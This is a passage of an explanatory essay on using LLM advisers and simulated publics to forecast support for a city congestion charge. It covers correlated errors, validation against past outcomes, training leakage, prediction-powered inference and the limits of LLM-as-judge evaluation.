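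But using the personas to compare versions of the charge can make a yes weaker evidence, especially on a platform like that of Chen and colleagues, where officials can revise a policy and run it again. Suppose the council tries up to five versions, stops at the first yes, and makes only changes that real residents wouldn't care about. If the simulated public's errors are independent from one version to the next, an unpopular charge will get at least one yes 83% of the time, and a popular one almost always will. The final yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Even if the simulated public's errors were unrelated to the adviser's, agreement would raise the council's confidence to 0.74, not 0.845. Officials should therefore report every version they tried.

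### Objections that the adviser missed

A simulated public can be useful without being a reliable predictor. Suppose the adviser's report never mentions shift workers, and a nurse persona objects that her shift ends after the last bus. Officials can check this against the timetable, which provides independent evidence that the persona can't. If the objection is correct, it matters whatever the value of φ.

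Flawed simulations can also prompt real people to point out what is missing. In an early version of the stadium simulation, everyone moved at the same speed, and one official immediately asked about people with disabilities. Another said that each graduate would probably have at least two relatives in the crowd. Neither point had come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation should include. The council could show its simulated interviews to bus drivers, shopkeepers and residents of the outer districts, and ask them what is wrong or missing.

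Personas are more likely to raise something new if they work from different facts. In GPS-Bench, exchanging messages improved agents' predictions when each agent had seen only the part of a policy that affected it. The officials could give each persona the bus timetable for its district, or real letters from people who live there.

Officials may be able to do much of this without personas. Before running the simulation, they should ask the adviser, in a single request, to list the most likely objections to the charge. They can then see whether 1,000 personas add any objections to the list.

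## How can real answers and known outcomes show what agreement is worth?

The council could replace a borrowed value of φ with a record of its own, by testing the adviser and the simulated public on transport measures in other cities whose results are already known. Officials would need to:

1. Fix the class of questions and the scoring rule, for instance whether a survey five to seven months after a measure started found majority support.
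2. List every measure that fits, including the unpopular ones, and take all of them or a random sample.
3. Put each city's plan to the adviser and the simulated public separately, with the model and prompts they will use for the congestion charge, and store both answers before anyone looks up the outcome.
4. Count the measures on which both were right, only one was right, and both were wrong.

If officials adjust the prompts after seeing the score, they need new cases to test the new prompts.

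### Fifty past measures

Suppose the officials find 50 measures and get these results:

| | Public right | Public wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Adviser wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Each predictor is right 70% of the time. Both are wrong on 20% of the measures, compared with the 9% we would expect if their errors were unrelated, so φ is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.52. They agree on 40 measures and are right on 30 of those, or 75%, which is five percentage points better than the adviser alone.

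Fifty cases leave a lot of room for chance, as the approximate 95% intervals show:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| φ | 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Share of agreements that were right | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Gain from agreement over the adviser alone | 5 points | −2 to 12 points |

The last row is the one the council cares about, and its range includes zero. With the same proportions, it would take about 110 cases to rule out zero and about 670 to estimate the gain to within two points. That many suitable measures may not exist.

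The intervals also assume that the cases are independent. If the 50 measures came from ten cities, five from each, and results within a city had a correlation of 0.2, the 50 measures would provide only about as much information as 28 independent cases.

The council also knows that both answers were yes, so the relevant figure is how often agreements on yes were right. If 28 of the 40 agreements were yeses and 19 of those were right, that figure is 68%, with an interval from 49% to 82%.

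### Outcomes that the models have already seen

A language model may know how a past measure turned out because its training text included the result. Suppose this was true of 20 of the 50 measures, and both predictors simply recalled the answer:

| Measures | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Adviser's accuracy | Agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with remembered results | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
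| 30 others | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| All 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 70% | 75% |

Nobody has recorded the result of the council's own charge yet, so the middle row applies. In that row, agreement is no better than a coin toss, although the full table looked fairly encouraging.

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) calls the missing condition "no training leakage" between the model's training data and the researcher's sample. Researchers seldom check whether it holds. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers validate simulated participants. It cites an earlier survey of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with people's predictions.

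Officials could use a model whose developers have published its training data, or test only on outcomes more recent than that data. For the largest commercial models, developers usually publish only the cut-off date of the training data. A measure has to run for six months before it has an outcome, so there are few cases on which to test a recent model.

Researchers can avoid the problem when they can list every question they care about. They draw a random sample from the list, test the model on it, and apply the result to the rest. Memorised answers don't distort the result, because they are as common in the sample as in the list. This method doesn't help the council, because its charge can't be on a list of measures with known outcomes.

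The cleanest test is to record forecasts now for measures that are about to start elsewhere, then wait for the outcomes. This is slow, and by the time the outcomes are known, the officials may have moved to a newer model with a different error correlation.

### From parking fees to a first congestion charge

Few cities have congestion charges, so most of the 50 measures would probably be routine ones such as parking fees and bus lanes. Suppose 36 of the 40 agreements were about routine measures and 29 of those were right, while the other four were about congestion charges and only one was right. The total is still 30 right out of 40. With only four cases, the true share of correct agreements about congestion charges could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%.

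Hullman and colleagues describe a common practice that runs into this problem. Researchers show that a model reproduces some human results, then use it on related questions where they have no human data. In one large replication project they cite, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Models in the same project reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model did both, a significant simulated result would be almost worthless as evidence, because the model would find effects about as often when people showed none as when they did.

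Subtracting the simulated public's average error on parking fees doesn't solve the problem, because the simulation may err in the opposite direction on a congestion charge. Spotify's engineering blog post *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* makes the same point about product experiments. A correction works only if the relationship between human and model answers stays the same. If it changes, even an infinite number of simulated answers will not reveal the effect on real users.

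### Correcting the simulation with a small survey

Officials can avoid this leap by asking some of their own residents about the charge itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of real answers with a large set of predictions without assuming anything about how good the predictions are.

Suppose officials survey 100 randomly chosen residents and build a persona from each one's age, district, commute and so on. They also build 10,000 personas from the profiles of other residents, drawn at random from the same population. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the estimate of real support is

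average simulated answer of the 10,000 + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the 100.

Say that 56% of the 10,000 personas support the charge, and that the 100 pairs of residents and personas answer as follows:

| | Persona says yes | Persona says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident says yes | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Resident says no | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Real support in the sample is 11 points below simulated support, so the estimate is 56% minus 11 points, or 45%. The estimate is one point above the survey's 44% because the 100 residents' personas were slightly less favourable than the 10,000. This suggests the survey happened to reach slightly too few of the residents who tend to say yes.

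The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulation is. Both groups of personas come from the same population and the same model, so their averages have the same expected value. The formula adds one average and subtracts the other, leaving only the expected answer of real residents. For example, if every persona answered yes, the estimate would be 100% + (44% − 100%), or 44%, which is the survey result.

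An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the samples officials might have drawn, but a particular sample of 100 can still be ten points off.

The guarantee also depends on how officials collect the data. If opponents of the charge are more willing to answer the phone, the method corrects the simulation towards the views of those who answered rather than those of the whole city. If the 10,000 profiles include too many cyclists, the two simulated averages no longer cancel. The developer must not have trained the model on these residents' answers, although here its training data can include text about Stockholm. The method estimates what residents would say today, so it can't correct for residents changing their minds once the charge begins.

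The correction is still needed when accuracy is high, especially for comparisons between groups, because the groups' errors can cancel in the city-wide figure but still distort the comparison. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Choosing how much weight to give the personas

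In the example, the correction made the estimate less precise. The survey alone has a typical error of 5.0 points, and the corrected estimate has one of 5.8, because the gaps between residents and their personas vary more than the residents' answers do. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness of the original method by giving the simulated answers an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average real answer + λ × (average of the 10,000 personas − average of the 100 personas).

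Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the personas. The best weight here is about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 44.3% and a typical error of 4.7 points.

To see how much the personas can contribute, let σ be the standard deviation of the real answers, s that of the simulated ones, and c the covariance between each resident's answer and that of their persona. With n real answers and unlimited personas, the variance of the estimate is

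(σ² − 2λc + λ²s²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = c/s², and it then equals σ²(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. A survey without personas would need n/(1 − r²) people to be as precise, so 100 human answers become worth 100/(1 − r²):

| r | 100 human answers become worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |

In the example, r is about 0.32, so the survey becomes as precise as one of 111 people. Adding a million more personas would not change that. Without the adjustable weight, the personas would have helped only if r were above 0.5, assuming that real and simulated answers vary equally.

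The correlation r compares each resident's answer with their own persona's, so it doesn't measure whether the model gets the city's total right. If the model gave exactly the right share of yeses but assigned them to residents at random, r would be zero and the personas would add nothing. A model that is 20 points too favourable can be very useful here if it predicts which residents are more likely to say yes.

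People's inconsistency also limits r. If residents who answered the question twice gave answers with a correlation of only 0.6, no prediction of their stable opinions could have an r above √0.6, or about 0.77. Even a perfect model of those opinions would then make 100 answers worth at most 250.

### The gains so far

In *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025), Broska, Howes and van Loon propose treating people as the gold standard in an experiment and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". They extend prediction-powered inference with a way to calculate how many people and predictions a study should pay for.

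Their own test used decisions about moral dilemmas. According to the review by Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Under the formula for a simple average, that gain corresponds to an r of about 0.35, and unlimited predictions would have raised the equivalent number of human decisions only to about 11,400.

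Surveys have produced similar gains. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) examined how to divide a small number of human answers between training the model and correcting its output. Hullman and colleagues report that its gains in effective sample size reached 14% with 100 human answers. Combining predictions from several models has done a little better in some randomised experiments, saving up to 20% of the human sample.

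Software guides can give a more favorable impression. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka plan an experiment with a budget of $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction. Their program recommends 970 people and predictions for another 7,500 simulated participants. This should be as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 people and no predictions, while the budget would pay for only 1,000 people. But the guide's data are invented, and the predictions have correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 with the outcomes. If the correlations were 0.35, the plan would be only as precise as an experiment with roughly 1,100 people.

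The guide also recommends a pilot study to measure the correlation before spending the rest of the budget. It warns against using the same answers to choose the weight λ and calculate the estimate, since that can introduce bias. Its program chooses the weight on one half of the human data and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves.

For a survey with many questions, officials could also vary how many people answer each one. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict which new questions will need the most human respondents. This would save the council nothing, because it has only one question.

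Hullman and colleagues object more bluntly that researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably may not need the model. I think this applies to the council. Getting the value of 111 interviews from 100 saves eleven interviews, but someone has to build and check thousands of personas to do it. The method looks more worthwhile for a national health survey, where each interview is expensive and small differences matter.

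### A much larger gain in Brazil

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo report a far bigger improvement. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website chose between pairs of proposals from a set of 67 taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Each proposal's score was the share of its pairings that it won.

Gudiño and colleagues treated the 267 volunteers as the whole population and tried to recover its scores from a random sample. Scores from a sample of 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. The researchers then trained language models on the sample's choices and had them predict the choices of some of the remaining volunteers from details such as age, education and political orientation. These predictions raised the figure to about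 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that the method helps mainly with samples below 30%.

The gain was huge partly because the smallest sample contained so little information. Thirteen people made roughly 430 choices, so each proposal appeared in only about 13 pairings, and its score was very noisy. A model can reduce that noise by learning from similar proposals among the other 66. The council has only one question, so it can't reduce noise this way.

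The council also needs a stricter measure of success than this one, which depends on how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Exaggerating every difference between proposals would barely lower a model's score. The predictions were not corrected for bias either, and all six models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated volunteers more accurately than those of other volunteers. A majority vote of the six did no better than single models, as we would expect if the models shared many errors.

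### When one model marks another's answers

The same correction can make a limited set of known outcomes more useful. Suppose officials have the adviser's forecasts for thousands of past measures but can establish the outcome of only 100. They could have a second model answer all the same questions, count the adviser as right whenever the two match, and use the 100 known outcomes to correct the score.

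Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They proved that for right-or-wrong scores no unbiased method can make 100 known outcomes worth more than 100/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between whether the adviser is right and whether the second model, the judge, marks it as right. They also proved that r² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the adviser's answers are. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of known outcomes needed, however many questions it marks.

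The actual saving depends heavily on shared errors. If the adviser and the judge are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, 100 known outcomes become worth:

| Errors of the adviser and the judge | Value of 100 known outcomes |
|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same question | 160 |
| Unrelated (φ = 0) | 136 |
| Correlated at φ = 0.5 | 112 |

When the judge and the predictor make the same mistake, the judge marks a wrong answer as right, so its marks are less informative. The value gets close to 200 only if both are right almost all the time and are never wrong together.

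Without the correction, a judge can rank the best adviser last. This happens if every adviser correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong, because each extra correct answer is counted as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions in the academic test MMLU, to mark ten leading models and got a badly disordered ranking.

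In the experiments, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time marked a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use. It assumes that the questions with known outcomes are a random sample and that the method uses only the scores, without modelling which questions are difficult. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of simple marks helped somewhat, though a similar limit of a factor of two applies to the weighted correction.

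A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. A judge of the adviser's forecast has no such advantage, because until someone surveys the residents, it can only make its own forecast.
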